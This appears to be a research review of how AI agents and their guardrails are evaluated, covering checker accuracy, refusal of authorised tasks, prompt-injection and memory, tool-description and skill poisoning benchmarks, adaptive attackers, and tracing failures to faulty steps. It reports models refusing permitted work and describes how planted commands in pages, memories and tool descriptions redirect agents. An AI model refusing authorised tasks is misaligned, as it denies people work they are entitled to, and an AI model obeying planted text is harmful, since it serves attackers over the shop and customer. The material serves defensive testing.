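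Seeing tool results helped the checkers only when they were also told the scope. Knowing who owns a file, for example, does not help a checker that has not been told to consider ownership. In tests with nine models under the same procedure, checkers that were not told the scope missed 58% of out-of-scope actions when they saw only the request and the tool calls, and 62% when they also saw tool results. With the scope stated, they missed 9% without tool results and 2% with them.

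A higher detection rate can come with many more false alarms. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker model with Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but wrongful blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. Opus had refused all 197 requests for a detailed judgement, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The original checker was also inconsistent. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions, so one pass over a small test set is not enough.

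When a policy changes, a guard model may continue to enforce a rule that no longer exists. *LPG* (2026) tests this by taking unsafe examples and deleting the rule that each one breaks, which makes the example acceptable. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built for guarding, did so in only 36%. It probably relies more on its training than on the policy it is given.

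A model may struggle to apply a whole policy at once, even when the policy is clear and current. In *SafePyramid* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the best average score, 54.2%, for applying a policy supplied in its prompt. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open guard model, improved from 23.6% to 52.4% when it judged one rule at a time, which takes more calls to the model.

### Three checks inside a running agent

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents and guardrails on 580 scenarios in customer service, email, calendars, finance, business data and internal documents. In 182 of the scenarios, a tool result contains a problem, such as an error message, missing fields or several possible matches. Six models attempted the scenarios in three frameworks for building agents (LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara). A run counts as correct only if both the tool calls and the final answer are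 right. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 on Vectara, scored 74.8%. Opus's score fell from 82.3% on tasks with one round of tool calls to 51.2% on tasks with seven.

For every model, the most common failure was leaving out a required call, for example by creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. Omitted calls made up 36% to 57% of failures, depending on the model and framework, while repeated calls made up 20% to 32% and wrong tools 13% to 25%. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two weakest models, omitted calls in about 55% of its failures, compared with about 47% for Opus 4.5, the strongest. These figures fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that stronger models omit calls while weaker ones choose badly.

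The researchers then added three checks to the LlamaIndex agents:

- An argument check asks whether the arguments fit the tool's schema and make sense in context.
- A coverage check looks for a needed tool that the agent has skipped.
- A relevance and cost check looks for redundant or irrelevant calls.

All three run before each tool step. If any of them flags a problem, the agent receives the reasons and can revise its plan up to twice. If a problem remains after the second revision, the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

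With Opus 4.5, the checks turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and 2 of 429 successes into failures, a net gain of 4.8 points that is very unlikely to be chance. Across the six models, gains ranged from 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro to 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved DeepSeek-V3.2's results by 5.5 points but barely affected the three strongest models. The checks run only when the agent proposes a tool call, so an agent that stops too early may never trigger them. This may partly explain why four in five of Opus's failures remained.

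The paper calls the 2 losses in 429 a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but this differs from the false-alarm rate defined above. It counts tasks rather than actions and leaves out every wrongful block that the agent overcame on a retry, so the real false-alarm rate could be much higher.

The paper also calls the checks "rule-based", although all three ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same model wrote the scenarios and judged the runs, so the checks and the judge probably make some of the same mistakes. If Sonnet wrongly classifies a call as unnecessary, the check will steer the agent away from it and the judge may then score the run higher for omitting it. Naik and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the judge a reference sequence of calls that at least two people had approved. The judge also agreed with human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases. But a 7% error rate is larger than the 4.8-point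 gain, so even a slight bias towards runs that the checks had corrected could matter. I think some of the gain is real, because the reference sequences constrain the judge, but its size is uncertain until a different judge grades the same runs. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the checks from that of the extra attempts.

### Rules or models?

A check written as ordinary code always gives the same verdict on the same input, but writing one requires a precisely stated rule. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, found that 85% of 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents stated no verifiable requirements. One policy read "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" without defining "unsafe".

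They then examined 126 requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Code could enforce 93 of them (74%), and all but five of these needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The table compares agents that had the rules only in their prompts with agents that also had the checks.

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, prompt only | Success, prompt only | Success, with checks |
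|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The checks reduced violations of the enforced rules to zero by design. The gains on the airline test, which had only 50 tasks, could be due to chance, but those on the other two tests are statistically significant. The gains probably occur because a blocked agent learns which rule it broke and can correct itself. Results from *LEANGUARD* (2026), a similar system, support this explanation. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without it, 70.9% when it explained its refusals and 68.9% when it refused without explanation. Only the last figure was significantly lower than the first.

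Code cannot judge tone, detect most invented facts, or decide whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. A developer could replace that last requirement with a rule that blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this rule perfectly, but it would still raise a false alarm when a customer writes "I want compensation for the delay". For policies that no program can decide in every case, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that engineering cannot remove the trade-off between blocking too much and too little. The argument sets no minimum for the average error, so a guardrail for such a policy can still be accurate in ordinary use.

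Model-based checks handle unclear cases better, but they can misfire on ordinary actions that look unlike their training data. *Parallax* (2026) tested 50 legitimate software development actions. Its rules blocked none, although a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a true false-alarm rate of up to 6%. The strictest configuration blocked 18, and a text classifier trained to spot planted instructions accounted for 14 of those.

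Model-based guardrails are also slower than rule-based ones. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that act in a physical or simulated space, tasks took up to 2.22 times as long with model-based guardrails as without them. A purely rule-based system was only slightly slower than no guardrail. The delay also depends on how the model-based check is designed. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that simulating the agent's possible next steps added 6.7 seconds per step, more than the 3.9 seconds the agent needed. A monitor that read the agent model's internal state added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds.

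Developers write a code-based check once and then maintain it, while a model costs money at every check. The guardrails in *Guardian Agent Bench* call Sonnet 4.5 three times before each tool step, and the paper reports neither the cost nor the delay. Claude Code applies fixed rules first, then a cheap filter, then a reasoning model for the few actions that the filter flags. This order seems sensible for most agents.

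### Refusing authorised work

An agent can be too cautious even without a separate guardrail, because its model may refuse tasks it is allowed to do. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 groups of four related tasks. Tasks in a group share their tools and general workflow but differ in whether they look risky and whether the agent is allowed to do them. The table shows results for tasks that look risky but are allowed, and for tasks that look safe but are not allowed.

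| Model | Looks risky but authorised: completed | Looks routine but forbidden: handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

Comparing the two versions of Qwen suggests that most failures on authorised tasks come from refusals rather than lack of ability. Kimi K3 handled forbidden tasks as safely as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many authorised ones, so this much caution isn't necessary for safety. The exact percentages are less certain, partly because a language model simulated the tools. The paper also reports that automatic helpfulness scores were within one point of human scores 91% of the time, but one point on the four-point scale can separate a pass from a failure.

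A team should measure the agent's own refusals before adding a guardrail. Otherwise, it may blame the guardrail for refusals the model would have made anyway, or add a check for actions the model already avoids.

### The same content in a longer text

Harmless text around a request can change a guardrail's verdict on it. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), She, Peterson and colleagues added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests. Five guardrail models changed their verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the models judged answers instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed. A single passage caused most of the effect, and increasing the number to ten added little.

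Much longer texts had a larger effect. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful passages in harmless text of increasing length. Across 13 guard models in their strictest settings, average detection fell from 76% at about 250 words to 25% at about 32,000. When they filled the same length with copies of the harmful passage, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore comes from the harmful part making up a smaller share of the text. Anthropic similarly found that adding the agent's messages and tool results to its action check made the check worse at catching unauthorised actions.

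Checking a long text in chunks raised the average score of six guardrails by 22%. But each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of the 32 chunks in a harmless document has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the guardrail will flag the document 48% of the time. Tests on short messages miss both the dilution and this build-up of false alarms, so testers should use texts as long as those the agent handles.

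### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Benchmarks such as *ToolSafe* (2026) and *OSGuard* (2026) score guardrails on one action at a time, which is harder than judging messages. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) notes that most guard models learned to recognise harmful content, but an unsafe tool call may contain none. For example, a call to `issue_refund` looks the same whether or not the customer has proved their identity. In *OSGuard*, one model correctly labelled every action from ordinary computer tasks, but no model had an average F1 above 0.48 on actions from runs with added risks.

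A guardrail that judges every single action correctly can still miss harm that comes only from the combination, such as two $90 refunds that together exceed the shop's $100 limit. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 cases in which every step looks legitimate but the whole sequence does harm. Four guard models rarely flagged the first step, which is reasonable, but they also missed most of the complete sequences. These were small models that read descriptions of the tasks without seeing what an agent did, so the result may understate what a current model with the full record could detect.

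*BraveGuard* (2026) trains guard models on complete runs for this reason. But complete runs are long, so the important steps may be harder to pick out. Code avoids this problem for limits that depend on a total. The shop's guardrail can add up earlier refunds on the same order and stop the second $90 payment without reading the conversation.

Where the history needs interpretation, a tester can compare two runs that end in the same call to check whether the guardrail uses it. In one, the customer proves their identity before the refund. In the other, they fail the identity check and the agent proposes the refund anyway. A guardrail that gives both calls the same verdict is not using the history, even if it scores well on single actions.

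## Tests with hostile text planted in documents, memories and tool descriptions

A returns page can be accurate, current and relevant to the customer's question and still contain a sentence telling the refund agent to send the money to a stranger's account. Ordinary quality tests would pass this page. It counts as a correct result for precision and recall, and an agent that obeys the sentence counts as faithful to its source. These tests don't check who wrote the sentence or whether that person had authority over the agent.

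### Information and commands

The agent should treat most of what it reads as information. If a page says customers have 30 days to return goods, the agent can use that fact in its decision. It should take commands only from the shop and, within limits, the customer. But the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, and an attacker's command can look just like the shop's.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts a command into an email, web page or other material that the agent will read during someone else's task. Researchers usually call it poisoning when the command ends up in the agent's memory or in a tool's description.

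In a test case from *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), the user asks the agent to open a checklist for taking on new suppliers, and the same file contains the attacker's text. Telling the agent to ignore every command in a document would not solve the problem, because to follow such a checklist, it has to act on some sentences in the file and not on others.

### A planted text and a clean run

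A test needs a legitimate task, hostile text planted in one component, a forbidden outcome that a program can check for, and a run of the same task without the planted text. For the shop, the task could be the $80 headphones refund, with the hostile text planted in the returns page. The forbidden outcome would be a payment to any account except the customer's, which would appear in the payment records.

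Small mistakes can make such a test meaningless. If the tester plants the text in a file that doesn't exist, the agent never sees it and appears to resist it. The software in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* aborts the run when this happens. If the forbidden outcome is any query to the supplier database, a legitimate query counts as a successful attack. If the test environment lacks something the task needs, the agent will fail with or without an attacker.

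Three rates describe the result:

attack success rate = attacked runs with the forbidden outcome / all attacked runs

task success under attack = attacked runs that complete the legitimate task / all attacked runs

task success without attack = clean runs that complete the task / all clean runs

The invented figures below show why all three are necessary.

| Defence | Attack success | Task success under attack | Task success without attack |
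|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| Blocks every tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops work when it finds a planted text | 2% | 5% | 79% |
| Removes the planted text and continues | 2% | 77% | 79% |

A defence that blocks every tool call looks best if testers measure only attack success. Stopping work protects the shop's money, but it lets anyone who can plant text shut the agent down. An agent can also complete the task and do the forbidden thing in the same run, so testers should report how often it completes the task without doing anything forbidden.

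Real models differ in similar ways. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 40 tasks, attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.4% of runs and against GPT-4o mini in 33.8%. But Haiku's task success fell more under attack, from 75.0% to 52.6%, compared with a fall from 77.5% to 62.6% for GPT-4o mini. Haiku may have abandoned some tasks after detecting the planted text. These figures are rough because an LLM judge graded the runs. When measured with executable tests, GPT-4o mini's task success without attack was only 37.5%.

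### Documents, emails and code

InjecAgent and AgentDojo, both from 2024, helped establish this kind of test for agents that use tools. WASP (2025) applied it to web browsing. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) notes that WASP separated partial progress towards the attacker's goal from full success.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest recent test, a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Participants controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a program. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it.

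Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of scenarios with at least one success gives a less comfortable picture: 13 of 37 for Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini. (The main results leave out four scenarios from an early round.)

These rates do not estimate how often attacks on real agents succeed. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, but real attackers usually don't have this information. The comparison between models is more useful, because most models faced a similar number of participants, who did not know which model they were attacking. Companies whose models were tested helped design the scenarios, but in nearly all of them a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action.

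### Memory

AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure what happens in the session where the agent reads the planted text. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that this misses attacks through memory. An agent might ignore planted text today, save it, and act on it next week. A test must therefore check whether the text enters memory and, separately, whether it affects a later session.

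*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows planted text through 155 runs, each a series of separate tasks with a shared memory. It adds the text once, to a tool result in the first task, and then lets the agent continue with ordinary work. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 runs that each stayed within one field, such as banking or travel. For the last two columns, a second model first refined the planted text for each memory system.

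| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks with the forbidden action | The same, refined text | Runs with at least one later forbidden action, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
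| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Graphiti retrieved the planted text in only a third of later tasks, probably because its search returns short extracted facts instead of the full record. A test of storage alone would give Graphiti and A-MEM the same rating.

The share of later tasks in which the agent took the forbidden action equals the share in which it retrieved the planted text, multiplied by the share of those in which it obeyed the text. For Letta, refining the text raised the result from 15.3% (0.649 × 0.236) to 46.3% (0.722 × 0.641). Most of the increase came from the agent obeying the text more often after retrieving it, so making the agent less likely to obey retrieved text could also reduce the risk, alongside better filtering of what it retrieves.

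A single-session test can also miss many of these failures. With Graphiti and the refined text, the agent took the forbidden action in the first session in 4.3% of runs, and in at least one later session in 30.1%. Part of the gap is because the agent had several more chances in the later sessions.

The attack is weaker when the memory already holds a lot of harmless material. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with tasks from several fields, after filling the memory with an average of 48 ordinary conversations. The forbidden action then occurred in 5.3% of later tasks with Memora, 4.7% with A-MEM and none with Letta, but it still occurred at least once in 45% of the Memora runs. A-MEM and Memora also answered the most questions about the harmless conversations correctly (77% and 75%, compared with 64% to 70% for the others), so systems that recall their history well may also recall planted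 text well.

*MemPoison* (2026) found higher rates with a different set-up. Ten agents answered 91% to 97% of questions correctly without an attack, but planted memories corrupted their behaviour in 55% to 67% of cases. Memory systems that stored whole records were the most vulnerable, and those that split records into separate facts were the least. This puts security in conflict with ordinary accuracy, because Zhou and colleagues found that replacing the user's own words with summaries made answers much worse.

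### Tool descriptions

An attacker who controls an MCP server can put a command in a tool's description, which the model reads before it calls any tool. *MCPTox* (2025) tests this with real MCP servers. In its tests, attacks designed for documents succeeded much less often when they were moved into tool descriptions. An agent's resistance to these reused attacks is therefore weak evidence that it can resist attacks written for tool descriptions.

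*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) planned 2,592 runs with four models, where agents handled email, confidential documents or cryptocurrency payments. It measures the attack success rate and how far that rate falls after a developer hardens the server, which is a substitution test applied to security. It calculates the rate only over runs that its checking program could complete, so readers also need to know how many runs it left out.

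*MCPXKIT* (2025) describes attacks in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool, even if the user never invokes the first. If the shop's agent had a weather tool from an outside company, that tool's description could affect how the agent calls `issue_refund`, and a tester who watched only the weather tool would miss the attack.

### How long a planted text lasts

| Where the text is | When the model reads it | How long it can act |
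|---|---|---|
| Retrieved document | When a search returns it | One task, but it can affect any other task whose search returns the same page |
| Memory | When the system recalls the note | Any later session, until someone deletes the note and its copies |
| Tool description | At every step while the tool is available | Until someone removes the tool or corrects the description |
| Skill file | When the agent loads the skill | Until someone uninstalls or repairs the skill |

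A document containing hostile text can cause problems for longer if the agent saves part of it to memory. An agent that obeys planted text may also save a record of having done so, which creates another copy of the text. In the runs with refined texts, 37% to 63% of the later tasks that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one such copy, depending on the memory system. Deleting the original note would not have removed these copies.

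In runs of up to 60 tasks from several fields, the forbidden action became less common over time with four of the memory systems. With Letta, it stayed at about 15% of tasks, even when more than 30 tasks had passed since the attack. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a part of memory that Letta supplies in every session.

A command planted in a tool description can reach the model on every call, including calls for customers with no connection to the attacker, because the description is loaded without a search. A provider could add the command after the shop has approved the tool, so comparing tool lists between sessions is also a security check.

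### Scans of published skills

The largest body of evidence on skill files comes from scans of public marketplaces. These scans inspect skills without running them, so they cannot measure how many agents would act on any hostile content in the files.

*MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills in seven registries. Two of its researchers examined them all and confirmed 400 as malicious, so 35% of the flags were false alarms. Three of the registries ran security checks but still contained 262 malicious skills that nobody had disclosed.

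*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) covered 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. Human reviewers checked a sample of the skills flagged by its two detectors. Of 133 skills that both detectors flagged, 3 (2%) were false alarms. One detector acting alone produced 20 of the 27 false alarms in the sample. The reviewers put openly offensive tools, such as those for security research, in a separate category. A security team with a legitimate use for these tools would count more of the flags as mistakes.

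Other scanners flag so many skills that most of the flags are probably wrong. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that a scanner based on GPT-5.3 flagged 38.8% of one collection as malicious, while Cisco's scanner flagged 16.7% of nearly the same skills. Some of these errors are systematic. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports critical findings for 11 skills in a library of research skills, but 8 of those skills name their own credential. The maintainers had already identified this as a common false alarm, because a skill has to read its own access key to use its service.

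A scanner that raises no false alarms in a test can still raise many in a marketplace. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) tested its own scanner, which flagged 250 of 270 malicious skills and none of 270 harmless ones. But the researchers had generated the harmless skills for the test, and they acknowledge that real ones would be harder. Even for skills like these, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 1.4%. At that rate, if one skill in 1,000 were malicious, only about 6% of the scanner's flags would be correct.

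Counts of confirmed cases are also a poor measure of how common the problem is. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious skills on the marketplace ClawHub, but its researchers didn't have time to check every flag and counted republished copies separately.

### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

A fixed set of attacks gives every model the same test, but the results depend on which models the attackers originally targeted. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a fairly vulnerable model, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so a test made only from them would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model.

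Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes both kinds of test. The fixed test uses 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, chose because they worked on several models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. For most models from other developers, the success rate with 15 attempts was between 24% and 53%.

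For the other test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 programming scenarios and then ran it on the same 40, with 200 attempts at each. It later trained a stronger attacker for longer. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models that reason before answering. The last column shows the results when Anthropic's probes also inspect tool results for planted commands.

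| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Between the first two columns, the scenarios stayed the same and the attacker improved. Opus 5 resisted nearly every attempt by the weaker attacker but failed against nine in ten by the stronger one. A low attack success rate therefore applies only to the attacker tested, and a fixed set of attacks can overstate safety. The high rates exaggerate the everyday danger, since a real attacker cannot usually practise on the exact task or try 200 times unnoticed. The probes reduced the rates for every model, but even with them, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

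An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% and 99%, so the attempts were evidently not independent, perhaps because nearly every attempt failed in some scenarios. Testers therefore have to measure repeated attempts, since they can't reliably calculate the result from the single-attempt rate.

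### Older results and current models

Comparisons can exaggerate how much newer models have improved. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks came from a competition that had targeted the older model, so some were tailored to it and none to the newer one. Anthropic now excludes a competition's target models from its comparison for this reason.

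Scores can also get worse without any change to the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that attackers beat Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The figure in the September system card is 4.8%. By then the results included nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, though Anthropic had also begun to run the test with its safety classifiers switched on. The headline is based on a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, which is weak evidence about the coding tests, where Opus 5 did far worse.

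Old models also matter because products may still use them. Anthropic's classifiers divert some requests from Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. In the test with the stronger attacker and no probes, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack was among them. The 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself may have been easier to resist, however, because the classifiers decided which requests to divert. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a replacement for Fable 5.1 on November 9, ten weeks after the system card appeared. A team that switches to the new model should repeat the tests with the whole product, including any older model that answers in its place.

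## Evaluation frameworks: scoring each component and tracing a failure to its source

When an agent refunds the wrong customer, its team doesn't know in advance which component is to blame, as a tester who had planted the fault would. Evaluation frameworks help the team find the source by scoring the parts of the agent separately and searching the trace for the step where the run went wrong.

### Four divisions and three scenarios

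Akshathala and colleagues divide an agent into four parts: model, memory, tools and environment. The model part covers whether the agent follows instructions and safety policies. Memory covers what the agent stores and retrieves, including passages from outside collections, so retrieved documents are not a separate part. Tools covers the choice of tool, its arguments, the order of calls and the response to errors. Environment covers permissions, guardrails and resource limits.

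The framework evaluates these parts in three ways. First, a program compares the log with a prewritten reference, such as the required order of tool calls. Second, a monitor checks for policy violations during the run. Third, an LLM judge grades the log, or an auditor agent gives the agent small tasks and checks what it did.

Problems in production at MontyCloud prompted the framework, but the published numbers come from a simulation with synthetic servers, logs and policies. Agents running on GPT-4o attempted three scenarios, three times each:

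- Cost: cut a cloud bill by 30% by shutting down underused servers, under rules that protect production systems and require approval for changes.
- Security: close off a storage area that had exposed sensitive data for five days, after switching on logging and without blocking authorised services.
- Diagnosis: find out, with several agents working together, why a payment service had slowed down. The cause was a network setting that someone had changed five minutes earlier.

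| Measure | Cost | Security | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Required tools used | 80% | 97% | 62% |
| Diagnosed before acting | 100% | 33% | 53% |
| Mandatory calls made with the right parameters | 100% | 67% | 62% |
| Consulted the policy before acting | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Checked dependencies before acting | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Memory precision | 33.7% | 30.0% | 75.6% |
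| Memory recall | 37.9% | 13.1% | 50.7% |
| Overall grade from the LLM judge | 72% | 85% | 100% |

The security agent completed every run and used almost all the required tools, so a conventional test would have passed it. But it usually acted before finishing its diagnosis, never checked what else depended on the storage area, and retrieved only 13% of the memories it needed. The auditor agent's six tests didn't expose these omissions, because the security agent passed them all. It could apparently perform such steps when asked and still leave them out of a longer task.

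In the cost scenario, the agent completed no runs because it stopped to ask permission before shutting down any servers. The scenario's rules required approval, so asking may well have been correct. A completion score can therefore hide good conduct as well as skipped steps.

One industrial case shows that an agent can finish a task without following the procedure, but not how often this happens. Each scenario was run only three times, so a rate of 33% probably means one run, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers acknowledge that their reference procedures may exclude other valid ones. They also counted failures in each division and found the most, 7.67 per run, among the tools in the diagnosis scenario, which involved several agents and so had more opportunities to fail. Another team could reuse the four divisions, but it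 would need its own list of required steps and would have to measure its own rates.

### What the available tools inspect

Mishra and colleagues instead sort evaluations by how much of the run they cover, into component, trajectory and outcome levels. For the refund agent, a component-level test measures the recall of its search program, a trajectory-level test checks the order in which the agent verifies identity and pays, and an outcome-level test checks the refund itself. This scheme is compatible with the previous one, which sorts evaluations by the part under test.

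For the trajectory level, the review suggests a progress rate, which is the share of steps that advance the task. Someone still has to decide which steps count. In the cost scenario, a request for permission could count as progress or as the failure itself. The review also notes that the field has no standard way to attribute a failure to planning, retrieval or answer writing.

Commercial tools differ in what they evaluate. Splunk concentrates on retrieved documents. It checked its sufficiency score against expert labels on an internal dataset and warns that performance may vary by use case. OpenAI's trace grading applies a developer's own criteria to the record of a run. *AgentRx* (2026), a research tool, analyzes a failed trace together with the policy and the tool schemas, and reports the critical step and the constraint that step violated.

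| Framework or tool | What it inspects | Reference data it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akshathala and colleagues | Obedience to instructions, memory, tools, guardrails | Required steps, correct memories and policies for each scenario | A separate score for retrieved documents |
| Splunk's context scores | Retrieved documents and the answer's faithfulness to them | No correct answer | Whether the documents are true and current |
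| OpenAI's trace grading | Any recorded step | Criteria from the developer | Proof that a step caused the failure |
| Bousetouane's seven criteria | Instructions, guardrails, tool schemas, supporting evidence | No correct answer | A separate score for memory |
| AgentRx | The steps of a failed run | The policy and the tool schemas | Errors in the policy or schemas themselves |

The last row matters when the context itself may be wrong. If the refund tool's schema gives the wrong unit for `amount`, a checker that compares calls against the schema will approve the wrong call.

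### Finding the faulty step by reading the trace

In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), experts annotated 148 traces from research and programming agents and marked 841 errors, an average of almost six per trace. The error categories include wrong tool definitions, poor retrieval and losing track of the context. The paper then tested eight models on finding the same errors. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on the research traces and 5.0% on the programming traces when both the location and the category had to be right. Nearly every model scored zero at recognising failures to handle the context.

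The task was difficult partly because the programming traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, too long for three of the eight models to process. Ignored instructions and formatting mistakes made up 42% of all errors, but this mix is partly artificial because the researchers had given the programming agent extra restrictions, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors.

Researchers have tested later evaluation tools on TRAIL, but the scores can mislead. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines localization accuracy as the share of a tool's reported errors that match an annotated one, so a tool could score 100% by reporting only its highest-confidence error. Reporting a real error that the annotators missed counts against a tool, which is why *AgentCompass* (2025) also looked for valid errors missing from the annotations.

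The benchmark Who&When tests whether a method can identify the one decisive error in each trace, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. It contains 184 annotated failures by multi-agent systems. Its successor, *Who&When Pro*, contains 12,326 failures, each created by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting one error, so the correct answer is known.

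*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods on both benchmarks with three recent models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max). The paper's own method, also called DeFA, first maps how each step used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. The table gives the range across the three models, using 300 text traces from Who&When Pro.

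| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within three steps | Pro, exact step | Pro, within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 15–18% | 61–73% | 68–72% | 89–92% |
| One step at a time | 22–27% | 59–61% | 66–72% | 87–88% |
| Binary search | 32–38% | 61–65% | 64–70% | 92–93% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 69–72% | 76–80% | 93–95% |

The scores on Pro are much higher, probably because each injected error is the only one in a run that had gone well until then. Real failures often contain several mistakes. Even on Pro, no method identified the type of error more than 41% of the time.

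The tolerant scores make every method look better, because a margin of three steps on either side covers seven steps, and many Who&When traces have only about ten. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) adds that neither exact nor approximate accuracy shows that a repair would work. Deng and colleagues tested the usefulness of DeFA's diagnoses more directly by feeding them to a program that revises skill files. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than when the same program ran without the diagnoses.

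### Recording what the model read

Who&When stores what each agent wrote but not the prompts and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this omission in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures by three agent systems, with the full input to every step. A programming agent that searched these traces correctly identified the faulty step 30% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% when the system's configuration was also removed. A team that logs only outputs therefore loses much of the evidence about an agent's context, including which policy page the agent was given.

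Newer models still struggle to find the faulty step. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna read TraceElephant's traces one step at a time and found the faulty step in 29% of one system's failures and 16% of another's. Early errors are the hardest to find. For Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs specialised agents, Chen and colleagues report 8% accuracy when the faulty step fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third. This is a problem for diagnosing the context, because a faulty instruction or schema is present from the first step.

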